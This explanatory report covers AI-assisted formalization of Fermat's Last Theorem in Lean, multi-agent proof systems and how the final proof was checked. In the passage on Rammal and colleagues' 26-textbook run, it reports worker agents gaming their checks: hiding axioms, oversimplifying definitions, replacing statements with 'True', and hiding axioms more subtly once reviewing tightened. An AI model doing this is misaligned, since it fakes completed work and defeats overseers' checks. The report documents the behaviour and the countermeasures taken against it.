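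Buzzard also asked an AI system to formalize the definition of Hilbert modular forms, one of the types of function he needs. The first attempt was wrong, the second was less wrong and the third was nearly right, but by then he thought writing the definition himself would have been easier. He reported this in April 2026, when he considered missing definitions the main obstacle to formalizing the whole theorem with AI.

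### A mistake from 1965

Buzzard had suggested that Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández formalize divided powers, which make sense of xⁿ/n! in settings where division is not always possible. For example, half of a whole number is not always whole, but x²/2 is whole whenever x is even. In *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025), they explain that a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs a construction based on divided powers. That construction depends on a theorem Norbert Roby published in 1965. While formalizing the theorem, they found a gap in Roby's proof.

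The gap came from a misquotation. For a number system R and an object M built over it, Roby constructed an algebra Γ_R(M). He needed to know what happens to it when a different number system S replaces R. The correct formula is

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M),

where S ⊗ M is the version of M that results from extending its coefficients from R to S. Roby had proved this formula himself in an earlier paper. But as Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, show, one of his lemmas used Γ_S(M) on the right instead. The difference matters. If R is the real numbers, and S and M are both the complex numbers, the correct formula gives polynomials in two variables and the misquoted one gives polynomials in one.

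The theorem was still true, and Roby's main idea survived. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched a sound argument along the same lines in a 1978 book. The repaired proof starts with polynomials with integer coefficients, which sit inside a larger system where dividing by n! is always possible, so xⁿ/n! has its ordinary meaning there. The proof then shows that these values stay within the part of the algebra that comes from the original polynomials, and that they carry over consistently to R and M. By December 2025 Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández had formalized all of this argument except one proposition, also from Roby's work. They assumed it as an axiom, so Lean's check of the repair depended on that proposition being true.

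Under the 1989 rule, the project could have assumed Roby's theorem too. This would have caused no error, since the theorem is true, but the project would not have found the gap in the proof. Mathematicians were right to rely on the result, but their reliance was poor evidence that they had checked the proof. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández note that specialists mostly treat these constructions as black boxes. Heavy use is some evidence that a theorem is true, though not that its proof is correct, because a false theorem would probably have led to visible contradictions. This evidence is weaker for a result that few people have used.

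One case can't show how often accepted proofs are wrong. Buzzard says that formalization has made him more "paranoid" about the literature than most of his colleagues. In the September 2026 Xena post, he mentions papers that assume results "known to the experts". An outsider might struggle even to find out exactly what those results state.

### The project in 2026

In early 2026 Buzzard concentrated on writing a detailed proof that a precise list of 1980s theorems implies Fermat's Last Theorem. In a lecture course at Imperial, he reduced the theorem to statements from that decade plus one modern result, a modularity lifting theorem. He planned to explain the proof of that result in three more lectures, and then he or Yang would begin formalizing it. He had found nothing in the argument that particularly worried him. In April he was confident of finishing the reduction by 2029, but could not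 see how anyone would formalize the rest by then.

Buzzard also organized a workshop in London for 6–10 July. Its funder, the technology company Logos Research, had proposed an experiment in which AI would formalize the results he needed, and perhaps the main ideas of the proof. In August, Anthropic's 11-day AI run produced a complete proof, including the older results he had planned to assume.

Buzzard says that the AI proof achieved some of his project's aims but not two others that he had promised his funder. One is to add the basic objects of modern number theory to mathlib in a form that others can build on. The AI proof already reused earlier work in this way, as Anthropic reports that it built on both mathlib and the Imperial project.

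Buzzard's other aim, which he considers perhaps the most important, is a document that lets people explore the modern proof, whereas the AI agents had formalized an older version. He wants the blueprint to begin with Fermat's Last Theorem and let readers open each step to see the argument behind it. In April the blueprint software could not yet do this, and the graphs for the first two chapters of the argument were not connected. He thinks Anthropic is unlikely to produce such a document, because the company will feel that its job is done.

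## How teams of AI agents share out a formalization

In Buzzard's project, volunteers finished tasks faster than he could write new ones. In 2026 several research groups handed planning, proving and reviewing to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a text editor, a search engine and Lean. These groups had difficulty keeping thousands of agents from delaying each other or building on definitions that did not match.

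### Thousands of agents in one repository

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how agents formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics in one week. The agents formalized and proved all 340 target definitions and theorems. In an earlier design, a lead agent wrote every statement and then started a separate prover for each theorem. This worked for a short paper or a single chapter, but the lead agent could not keep track of anything longer.

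The team therefore organized the work like a large software project. All the code is kept in a shared repository that records every change, and each agent edits its own temporary copy.

1. A sketcher agent reads a chapter and writes its definitions and statements in Lean, with placeholders for the proofs.
2. A prover agent takes one theorem, tries to prove it and proposes the result as a change.
3. Two reviewer agents read the proposal. One compares the statements with the book, and the other looks at the quality of the code.
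4. If both approve and the whole project still compiles, the change joins the shared version.

An agent that gets stuck writes a short file describing the problem, and maintainer agents work through these files.

The system could merge only one change at a time into the shared version, and the queue became a bottleneck. Other changes merged while one waited, so it might no longer fit when its turn came. Its agent then had to update it and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed a problem report, which led the system to start more agents. About 13,600 of the 30,000 agents were reviewers. About 3,500 agents got a change merged, 4,700 stopped because their task depended on unfinished work, and faults or restarts cut off another 6,100.

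Definitions also caused trouble. Agents working on three different chapters each defined N-partitions, lists of N whole numbers in decreasing order. The definitions were equivalent, but Lean treats them as different objects, so results about one did not apply to another. Two chapters eventually switched to a shared version. The third had 8,000 lines that depended on its own definition, so the agents kept it and proved it equivalent to the shared one.

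A harder case was the Bender–Knuth involution, a procedure for rearranging a table of numbers that the textbook takes five pages to define. Agents defined it twice, for different purposes, and got it wrong both times. Provers then proved every lemma that happened to hold for the faulty versions. Where a lemma was false, they left counterexamples and comments, but none of them traced the problem to the definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that they made this worse by stressing progress on proofs in their instructions and telling reviewers to protect existing code. The kernel accepted no false lemma, but agents that each saw one piece had little reason to question a shared definition. The researchers paused the run several times and had a fresh agent report on the state of the whole project.

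### Scheduling 26 textbooks

*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 26 textbooks. An orchestrator agent reads each book and draws up a graph of tasks, so that a worker receives a theorem only once the definitions it needs are ready. The queue now takes changes in batches and compiles each batch once. If a batch fails, the software splits it repeatedly until it finds the faulty change, which takes about four more rounds for a batch of 16.

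Two other additions deal with failure. When a worker fails, an analyst agent writes notes that the next worker must read before trying again. After each merge, a supervisor checks the affected targets against the book and creates tasks to fix any defects. The researchers measured what each part contributed by removing it and rerunning the system on a small book with 39 targets. With the same model and the same budget, the results were:

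| Version of the system | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 77% |
| Without the orchestrator's re-planning | 64% |
| Without notes on failed attempts | 57% |
| Without the supervisor | 51% |

The gaps may differ on longer books, but in this test checking finished work against the source mattered more than re-planning.

Across all 26 books, the system completed 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71%. The share ranged from 99% for an introduction to real analysis to 40% for a course on representations of Lie groups. The researchers stopped each run when further progress became very expensive.

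They also report that workers cheated. Some hid axioms deep in the code, and some replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with an oversimplified one, which affected every statement that used it. Stricter reviewing reduced the cheating, but workers responded by hiding axioms more subtly. The team's list of forbidden tricks includes keeping a theorem's name and description while replacing its statement with `True`. The team also wrote software that flags suspicious patterns for reviewers, such as a proof that just returns one of its assumptions.

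### Statements that nobody can edit

Chen and colleagues designed Prove2Me to do without the queue. In a shared repository, a change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, so somebody has to control the order of changes. Prove2Me avoids this by storing statements and proofs separately:

1. An agent submits a theorem, consisting of a description in ordinary language, the definitions it imports and a Lean statement that ends in a placeholder. If it compiles, the platform stores it permanently, and nobody can edit it afterwards.
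2. Any agent can submit a proof as a separate file. The file must prove exactly the stored statement, with no placeholders or new axioms. An agent can also submit a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation.
3. An agent that finds the theorem too hard can submit a proof-sketch. This is a complete proof of the target that may import other theorems on the platform, including ones that nobody has proved.
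4. Each unproved import is a task of its own, and an agent can work on it without downloading the parent.
5. Once all the children have proofs, the platform marks the parent as proved. If the parent was itself a child of some larger theorem, the same rule applies one level up.

A sketch, like a Lean proof that relies on placeholders, establishes only that the children together imply the parent. Lean has to check this only once because the statements cannot change. If someone could alter a child later, the children might no longer imply the parent. The drawback is that to fix even a small flaw in a statement, an agent has to submit a new statement and write a new sketch that uses it.

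*Choir* (Qi and Weber, 2026) fixes statements in a similar way but runs through an ordinary GitHub repository. One agent writes the statements, and volunteers' agents prove them or split them further. Software rejects any submission that changes a published statement. In Lean, the check covers every definition that the statement depends on. In Isabelle and Rocq, it compares only the text, so a worker could change a statement's meaning by adding an assumption elsewhere, without altering the wording.

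### The Sensitivity Conjecture in pieces

Chen and colleagues illustrate the platform with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. The main theorem concerns the n-dimensional hypercube, whose corners are the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. An edge joins two corners if their strings differ in exactly one place. Half of the corners have an even number of ones, and no edge joins any two of these. Huang proved that if you choose more than half of the corners, at least one of them has √n or more chosen neighbours.

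The proof uses a matrix, a square grid of numbers with one row and one column for each corner. It relies on the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Start with

A₁ = [0 1; 1 0] and Aₙ = [Aₙ₋₁ I; I −Aₙ₋₁],

where a semicolon starts a new row and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The proof-sketch for the theorem imports four children:

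- **Eigenvalues.** Half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n and the other half are −√n.
- **Edges.** The entry of Aₙ for two corners is 1 or −1 if an edge joins them, and 0 otherwise.
- **Interlacing.** Take a symmetric matrix with N rows and keep only m of them, along with the matching columns. The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the (N − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
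- **Degree.** If a symmetric matrix has entries −1, 0 and 1, and is zero wherever a graph has no edge, then some vertex has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.

To combine them, we keep only the rows and columns of the chosen corners. Here N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹. The 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ is √n, because exactly half of its eigenvalues equal √n. By interlacing, the smaller matrix has an eigenvalue of at least √n, and the degree lemma then gives the required corner.

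An agent can prove the interlacing lemma without any information about hypercubes. But how a lemma is stated still affects how easy it is to use in the larger proof. For example, the agent that stated the degree lemma wrote it for any relation between points instead of for Lean's standard graph type, which made it easier to apply to a subset of the cube.

The false lemma mentioned earlier came from another branch of this project. One agent disproved it, and another restated it as `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which completed the branch.

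The agents facing the faulty Bender–Knuth definitions had also found counterexamples, but they left them in comments and problem reports. Prove2Me attaches a disproof to the false statement, where everyone can see it. This may be why the agents there recovered quickly, though their problem was also smaller and easier to locate.

### What people read

Anyone with an agent can add statements to Prove2Me, and some will be false or meaningless. Chen and colleagues call each project a mission and ask people to read only its small audited core. The core contains the goal, the definitions that the goal depends on, and a list of milestones, which are the main lemmas of the proof. A person called the captain has an agent draft these in Lean and must then confirm each statement. A moderator reviews the mission before it opens. After that, agents can add any number of intermediate lemmas without human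 review.

Each milestone pairs a statement in ordinary language, usually copied from the source, with the Lean theorem that the captain accepts as its formal version. All agents who need the result can use that theorem, which should prevent the duplication that occurred with N-partitions. Contributors earn credit when other contributors' proofs import their statements, so they have a reason to write reusable statements.

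Many captains cannot read Lean, so the platform provides a read-back. An auditor agent receives the Lean statement and its definitions, but not the source, and translates them into ordinary mathematics. The captain then compares the translation with the source. An agent that had seen the source might describe what the Lean was supposed to mean rather than what it actually means.

One example comes from a mission on writing n! as a product of different whole numbers larger than n. For instance, 6! = 720 = 8 × 9 × 10. This uses every number from 7 to 10 except 7, which equals 10!/(6!)². The drafted theorem states that, in general, some of the numbers from n + 1 to M multiply to n! exactly when some of them multiply to M!/(n!)². In the read-back, the auditor agent pointed out that the theorem does not require the two sets to be complementary and that it includes the case n = 0. The captain could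 then decide whether the theorem matched the source.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) divides the work similarly for research papers in economics and computation. Agents have fully formalized 20 papers, and the library has grown to 986,391 lines. For each paper, people need to check only one compact file containing its definitions and theorem statements. Garg reports that errors are most common in translating these statements, and that the project needs more contributors who know Lean well enough to check them.

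### Size, cost and time

Chen and colleagues compare the combinatorics textbook with four missions, which cover a paper on matrix completion, the Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem from complexity theory, and textbooks on bandit algorithms and linear optimization.

| Run | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | About $100,000 |
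| 26 textbooks (Rammal and colleagues) | 484,000 | Thousands | About 7 per book | Given only in tokens |
| Matrix completion (Prove2Me) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann (Prove2Me) | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Bandit algorithms (Prove2Me) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Linear optimization (Prove2Me) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

Six agents on Prove2Me produced more code for $400 than 30,000 agents did for $100,000, but this is not a controlled comparison, because the sources differed in difficulty and the Prove2Me contributors had newer models. The choice of model can matter a great deal. When Rammal and colleagues ran their system on the 39-target book with the same budget for each model, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%.

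The costs also measure different things. The Prove2Me figures are $200 for each contributor's monthly subscription, whatever the computing actually cost. The $100,000 is an estimate of metered use. A model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, and providers charge much less for text they have cached. Gloeckle and colleagues had no record of how much caching took place, so they estimated it. For a conversation of T equal turns, they took the cost of input to be proportional to

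- 0.5T² + 0.5T without caching, and
- 0.05T² + 3.05T with caching.

The average conversation had about 55 turns, which gives 1,540 without caching and 319 with it. Caching would therefore have saved about four-fifths of the input cost and reduced the total from $430,000 to roughly $100,000. The estimate treats all conversations as equally long, although some types of agent averaged 13 turns and others 235.

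Counts of agents are not comparable either. Gloeckle and colleagues counted every short session as an agent, whereas Chen and colleagues counted each agent that a contributor launched, however long it worked. Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a run covered. In Rammal and colleagues' library, the real analysis course needed about 13 lines per completed target and the Lie groups course about 680. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which produced 153,853 lines from 479 pages of analysis textbooks in about three weeks. Still, the table shows that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can now produce a formalization as long as one that recently took a company thousands of agents.

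### How often the statements are faithful

The 43% faithfulness rate that Chen and colleagues cite comes from a much weaker system than the agent teams. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) took 378 short-answer problems from a standard mathematics test. A small language model answered each problem 32 times, and another small model translated the most common answers into Lean. Lean accepted at least one proof for 28% of the problems, for a total of 314 proved statements.

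Software sorted these statements into types. One annotator then checked 45 examples chosen from across the types:

| Type of statement | Share of proofs | What the annotator found |
|---|---|---|
| A real calculation | 40.1% | 6 of 6 faithful |
| A true fact about divisors, existence and so on | 33.4% | 0 of 6 faithful |
| A trivial identity, X = X | 22.9% | Not faithful |
| Apparently false | 2.5% | Wrongly flagged by the software |

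One problem had the answer 129, but its formal version stated only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129, which is true but leaves out the problem. The real calculations and the wrongly flagged cases together make up about 43%.

The samples are very small. If a third of the real calculations were unfaithful, a sample of six would still contain only faithful ones about 9% of the time. Bourigault and colleagues describe the audit as a diagnostic exercise and do not claim that their results apply to agents. The audit is good evidence that Lean can accept many irrelevant statements, but it does not measure how often agent teams produce them.

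Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, studied agents working on a whole textbook. The agents completed 84 of its 175 statements. A language model then judged whether each Lean statement implied the book's version. To test the judge, two of the researchers regraded 10 statements it had passed and 10 it had failed. They agreed with all the passes and eight of the failures; in the other two cases, the judge had misunderstood mathlib's conventions. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of passes and failures, the sample does not show how many statements were faithful.

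The errors they found were easy to overlook in code that compiles. One definition in the book introduced three quantities, and the Lean version included only one. Several theorems had gained extra assumptions. Another theorem covered matrices of every size, but the agents had proved it only for sizes 1 to 7.

Rammal and colleagues also used language models to grade faithfulness, then asked mathematicians who knew Lean to review one of the 26 books. The reviewers approved most of it but concluded that the hardest statements were not faithful. Two theorems near the end depended on added axioms. One of them also used a definition of an eigenvector that allowed the zero vector, which would make every number an eigenvalue.

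The same reviewers found an extra assumption that was correct to add. The book claimed that certain numbers of absolute value one must be roots of unity, meaning that some positive power of each equals 1. But (3 + 4i)/5 is a counterexample, so the theorem needed another condition. Being faithful to the source can therefore conflict with being mathematically correct, and a rule against all added assumptions would have ruled out this repair.

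### Whether auditing the core is enough

Errors in intermediate lemmas can waste effort but do not threaten the goal, since the kernel checks how agents use the lemmas. The same is true of errors in translating the milestones that help agents coordinate, as long as people have checked the goal and its definitions.

However, the three faithfulness studies looked mainly at translations of source material, which are the statements that would belong in a core. Restricting the audit to the core tells people where to look but doesn't make those statements more accurate. It saves the most reading when a project has one short goal, as in Anthropic's Fermat run, which Chen and colleagues report took place on Prove2Me. A textbook has no single goal. The combinatorics project had 340 targets among 5,900 Lean declarations, so a core audit would cut the reading by more than nine-tenths. People would still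 have to check 340 items and their supporting definitions, and Gloeckle and colleagues only spot-checked theirs.

The read-back makes added assumptions easier to see than omissions. An added assumption appears in the translation, where the captain can notice it. If the Lean version leaves out two of three quantities, the translation will describe the remaining one accurately, and the captain has to notice what is missing. Chen and colleagues give no figures for how often captains catch either kind of error. The comparison also has to use the original source. In the *M2F* output that Meek and colleagues examined, 1,834 of 1,864 descriptions came from the system that had written the Lean, so agreement between the descriptions and the Lean showed only that the system was consistent with itself.

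Fixed statements block several of the tricks that Rammal and colleagues saw. On Prove2Me, an agent working on a proof cannot weaken the goal, simplify one of its definitions or add an axiom. An agent could mislead people only earlier, while drafting the core for the captain to approve.

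## The AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026

Anthropic's Fermat run is the extreme case of auditing only the core, because the statement to be proved was a single line of Lean. According to Anthropic, the resulting proof is the largest ever constructed in Lean.

The formalization began as an experiment by Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and whose group at Columbia University built Prove2Me. Peng wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on the theorem. Several early attempts failed. The agents had some success at first, but they quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), Peng's lab at Columbia, adds that the agents also duplicated work.

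The team then moved to Prove2Me, which stored the project's state outside any agent's memory. Agents used the shared graph of statements to decide what to prove next and searched plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. Excluding roughly 700,000 lines of generated boilerplate, about 7% of the final proof comes from the earlier failed attempts. The often-quoted 11 days does not include the time spent on those attempts.

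DAPLab concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. The before-and-after comparison is only modest evidence for this, because the successful run also used a new harness (the software that runs the agents) and DAPLab is assessing its own platform. The ablation test on the 39-target textbook, in which Rammal and colleagues removed one component at a time, is clearer evidence that coordination tools help.

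### Eleven days

The run started in the early hours of 7 August and reached its goal at 10 pm on 17 August. Dozens of agents took part, all using an internal research model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion tokens.

The formalization followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. As in the Imperial project's proof, a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p would give a Frey curve. The agents had to prove that this curve is modular. Roughly, this means that the numbers of solutions to its equation modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. Each modular form has a whole number called its level. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then gives a second form, of level 2, whose coefficients agree with the first form's modulo p. But no form of the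 required kind has level 2, so the solution cannot exist.

Anthropic's timeline of the run shows when the agents finished the main parts:

| When | What the agents proved | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Taylor–Wiles primes exist | Helps to show that the Frey curve is modular |
| Day 2 | The 3–5 switch | Lets the argument use the prime 5 where 3 does not work |
| Day 5 | A case of Mazur's theorem | Shows that the Frey curve meets a condition of Ribet's theorem |
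| Day 8 | The central step of Ribet's theorem | Changes the level of a form |
| Day 11, 11:05 am | A case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Supplies the modular form from which Wiles's argument starts |
| Day 11, 10 pm | Modularity lifting and the rest of Ribet's theorem | Turns a match modulo 3 or 5 into a full match, then lowers the level to 2 |

The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by Day 2 and more than 10,000 by Day 6. On Day 7 the number of proved theorems that the goal depended on fell, because the agents had rearranged its dependencies. The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems they proved in all.

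Large parts of the proof were sometimes complete except for one unproved statement. On Day 9, the agents had all sixteen steps of one major result in place, but every step depended on the same unproved foundational statement. On the last evening, only one statement remained open. Within seconds of an agent proving it, the update passed up the dependency graph, through modularity lifting and Ribet's theorem, to Fermat's Last Theorem.

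People at Anthropic wrote the one-line goal and no other Lean or mathematics. They sometimes offered encouragement or suggested priorities. In one message, Peng wrote "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" but did not say how to build it. A human reviewer also commented on which of Mazur's arguments a finished part had used.

Before the run, mathematicians had already split the argument into named theorems and written explanations of how they fit together. The opening steps follow the Imperial project's blueprint, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and from an earlier formalization of the theorem for certain primes. The run therefore shows that agents can divide a known proof into tens of thousands of pieces, but it is weaker evidence that they could find the top-level division themselves.

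### Agents reviewing each other's statements

Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Lean cannot check whether an unproved statement is true.

One review checked the statement that the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, which appears in a case of Mazur's theorem, has only the rational points (5, 9), (5, −10) and a point at infinity. The reviewing agent substituted the first two points and found that both sides of the equation equal 90 in each case. This shows that the points lie on the curve, but not that there are no others. For that, the agent relied on its memory of work by the number theorist John Cremona. A review could be much quicker than a proof because the agent was allowed to rely on memory in this way.

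The agents' recall was not always reliable. On Day 8, an agent checking a test case first recalled that a certain family of algebraic objects has one member. But in a known formula, each member contributes a fraction of the form 1/k and the fractions must add up to 5/12, which no single fraction of that form equals. The agent then counted in another way and got two, which fits because 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

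A reviewer's mistake on Day 11 shows the value of working out an example. The reviewer, an AI agent, had approved a lemma about "model domination", part of a branch on algebraic objects called Cartier modules. Another agent showed that the lemma was false as written by calculating a case that the reviewer had settled with a general argument. The reviewer reported its error at 7:54 am, before any agent had written a proof that relied on the lemma. If the second agent had only reread the general argument, it might have been convinced too.

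The agents found the other well-documented mistake at 8:25 that evening, about an hour and a half before the end. One agent had approved a lemma, and a second agent objected. The first agent rechecked its reasoning and found that it had cancelled a multiplication on the wrong side.

The lemma is about abelian varieties, which are geometric shapes whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by r means adding r copies of it. In simplified form, the lemma took two maps F and G and claimed that

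if r·F(x) = r·G(x) for every x, then F = G.

The reviewer had accepted this because multiplication by r reaches every point of the shape. That is not enough, because two different points can still land on the same point. For example, if r = 2 and the shape is a clock whose hour hand can point anywhere from 0 to 12, every position is the double of some position, so doubling reaches the whole clock. But 3 and 9 both double to 6, because 18 o'clock is the same position as 6 o'clock.

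Doubling can be cancelled when it comes first. If F(2x) = G(2x) for every x, then F and G agree everywhere, because every position has the form 2x. In the lemma, the multiplication came last, and in that case cancelling can fail. Suppose F leaves the hand where it is and G moves it forward 6 hours. Then 2·G(x) = 2x + 12, which is the same position as 2x = 2·F(x), although F and G are different.

The claim would have been true if both maps had respected addition, meaning that F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y). Moving the hand forward 6 hours does not respect addition, because it sends 0 to 6. For abelian varieties, two maps that respect addition and agree after multiplication by r must be equal. But the lemma did not require every map it used to respect addition, so it allowed shifts like the one on the clock. The second agent had based its objection on such a shift. The reviewer concluded that it had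 been wrong about which side to cancel on and about what the lemma assumed, and decided to post a correction.

At 5:51 pm the same day, an agent writing its own statements had also tried to cancel a multiplication on the wrong side. It noticed the mistake and rearranged the calculation to put the multiplication first. All the agents used the same model, so they may have been prone to the same mistakes. If so, a second reviewer is less useful than one whose mistakes are independent of the first's.

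Claude selected most of the published excerpts, and the timeline does not give the number of statements that reviewers approved, rejected or judged wrongly, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Because the kernel also checked the proofs, a reviewer's error could only waste time, but finding false statements early still saved a lot of work. On Day 9 an agent found a false statement at 10:10 am, and by 12:54 pm the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch. In a project without a kernel, a false lemma that every reviewer approved would become part of the result.

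### From "Proved" to a complete check

Soon after Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, someone on the team asked in the group's chat whether all of it was now formalized. A Claude agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The agent was cautious because the platform compiles each proof separately, using only the statements of its children. This leaves room for errors in how the pieces connect. For example, suppose that the proof of A uses B and the proof of B uses A. Lean can accept both files, because they establish

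B ⟹ A and A ⟹ B.

Both claims hold even if A and B are false. Someone therefore has to check that the graph has no cycles and that every chain of dependencies ends in a statement whose proof depends on no others in the graph. The platform's records could also be wrong, for example by linking a proof to the wrong statement.

The team and others then checked the proof in several ways:

1. **Every piece again.** On the morning of 18 August the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, outside the platform. The agent's message the night before had set out what this recheck should cover. Each proof had to match its stated theorem and use only the standard axioms and its declared children, and the graph had to be free of circles.
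2. **One build.** The next day the team built the whole proof as a single Lean project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on a placeholder or on anything other than Lean's three standard axioms. It also derives mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Anthropic's version.
3. **A fixed statement.** The team ran comparator on the released files. This confirmed that the theorem matches one in a reference file that imports only mathlib, and it replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel.
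4. **A second kernel.** The team also ran nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in Rust. It accepted every declaration. The team had made small changes to speed it up but left its rules for judging proofs alone.
5. **An outside run.** Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself.

The limit on axioms matters because a false proof can look convincing in the editor. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. When asked for a piece at a position extremely far past the end of the text, the function's logical definition correctly returns an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The security company used both versions to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines. Lean displayed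 its usual check marks. But running compiled code inside a proof adds an extra axiom, which appears in the axiom list, so Anthropic's build would have rejected the proof.

This bug was outside the kernel. A kernel fault might not show up in the axiom list, so the nanoda run is useful. With it, two separately written programs would have to accept a false proof.

Buzzard's run is valuable because he does not work for Anthropic, though he relied on the company for access to a machine with 500 GB of memory. He reports on Xena that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as mathlib, even with 96 processor cores. Others can repeat the check in principle, but few have a computer that powerful.

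He had at first ignored the email announcing the proof because he did not know the sender and assumed it was from a crank. Filtering by sender is reasonable for proofs on paper, which take experts months to read, but here the sender's reputation did not matter once he had run the checks.

AI-written Lean is not always tested this way. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which include some Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on that collection.

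### Theorems that prove less than their names suggest

The checks establish that the agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but not whether a theorem with a famous name used in the proof matches the result mathematicians know by that name.

Some parts of the formalization are narrower because the goal needs no more. Buzzard notes that the formalized part of Mazur's work handles the Frey curve only for primes p of at least 17. A separate proof for regular primes covers the smaller odd primes, since every odd prime below 37 is regular. Every exponent n above 2 has a divisor d that is either an odd prime or 4. If n = dm, then aⁿ = (aᵐ)ᵈ, so a solution for n would give one for d. Fermat himself proved the case of 4.

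*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) compared selected parts of the code with the papers they were based on. One AI agent compared each statement with its source and reported differences. A second agent checked the report against the paper and the code, looking especially for apparent mismatches that had an innocent explanation.

The definition of a modular elliptic curve shows what such a difference looks like. For a prime ℓ, let N be the number of points on the curve E modulo ℓ, including the point at infinity, and set aℓ(E) = ℓ + 1 − N. The Lean definition requires a suitable modular form f whose coefficients satisfy

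aℓ(f) = aℓ(E)

for all primes ℓ outside a finite set. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor use a geometric definition, under which there must be a non-constant map to E from a particular curve built out of modular forms. Number theorists know how to get from matching coefficients to such a map, but Asher did not find that step in the Lean code. Anyone who needed the map would have to formalize the connection first.

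The paper and the Lean version differ in a similar way in the part that leads to level 2. The paper compares two Galois representations, which describe how certain symmetries act. The Lean version is specific to the Frey curve and requires only that coefficients agree modulo a suitable ideal. Asher did not establish that the code contains the argument linking the two versions.

None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error in the papers or in Lean. Because the audit covered only selected statements and relied on AI agents, it cannot rule out errors elsewhere in the literature. It does show that a theorem's name does not reliably describe its contents. Anthropic warns in its documentation that none of the restricted theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

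These restrictions cannot weaken the final result, which the kernel has checked in full. But someone who searches the code for Ribet's theorem expecting the textbook version will find a more restricted one.

### Copies and repairs

About two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude how the proof compared with the Imperial project's code and what would keep it out of mathlib. Most of the figures on the code's condition come from Claude's answer.

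Much of the proof is repeated. Besides the 29,511 main theorems, the files contain about 533,000 helper lemmas, each usable only within its own file. About 40% of the theorem statements in these files are exact copies of a statement in another file. About a fifth of the lines are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

The division of work explains much of this. Agents could search for and reuse the main statements on Prove2Me, but each agent proved its own statement in isolation and wrote whatever helpers it needed. Ullrich (2026), a developer of Lean, found that the median file has 63 lines, compared with 186 in mathlib. He thinks this is probably because the platform gives each theorem its own files and keeps the statement and proof separate.

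People produce duplicates too, but apparently far fewer. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) presents a tool that finds equivalent statements even when their wording differs somewhat. It found 1,747 redundant proofs among 286,264 statements in mathlib and two other core Lean libraries, or about 0.6%. The methods differ, but the tool found much less repetition even though it searched more broadly than a word-for-word comparison.

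Copies of a lemma make a proof slower to compile and more work to repair, since a change that breaks one copy will probably break the others. They do not make the proof less correct. When the team moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed. Of these, 5,672 (19% of all proof files) needed individual repair.

This happened even though the agents had tried to protect their proofs from outside changes. Generated opening sections make up 31% of the code by size, and they switch off some of the facts that Lean would otherwise apply automatically. About 11,700 files also set their own limits on Lean's computation. Some allow 2,000 times the default, and others have no limit. Mathlib has five such settings, each for a single declaration.

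Agents may be able to do the repairs as well. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive in which AI agents, automated checks and human overseers keep independently written proofs working as Lean and mathlib change. The agents restored compatibility after upgrades, although some of their work needed further repair. Alternatively, the Fermat proof could stay on an old version of Lean permanently. It would remain just as valid, but it would be hard to combine with newer work.

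### Whether anyone needs to read it

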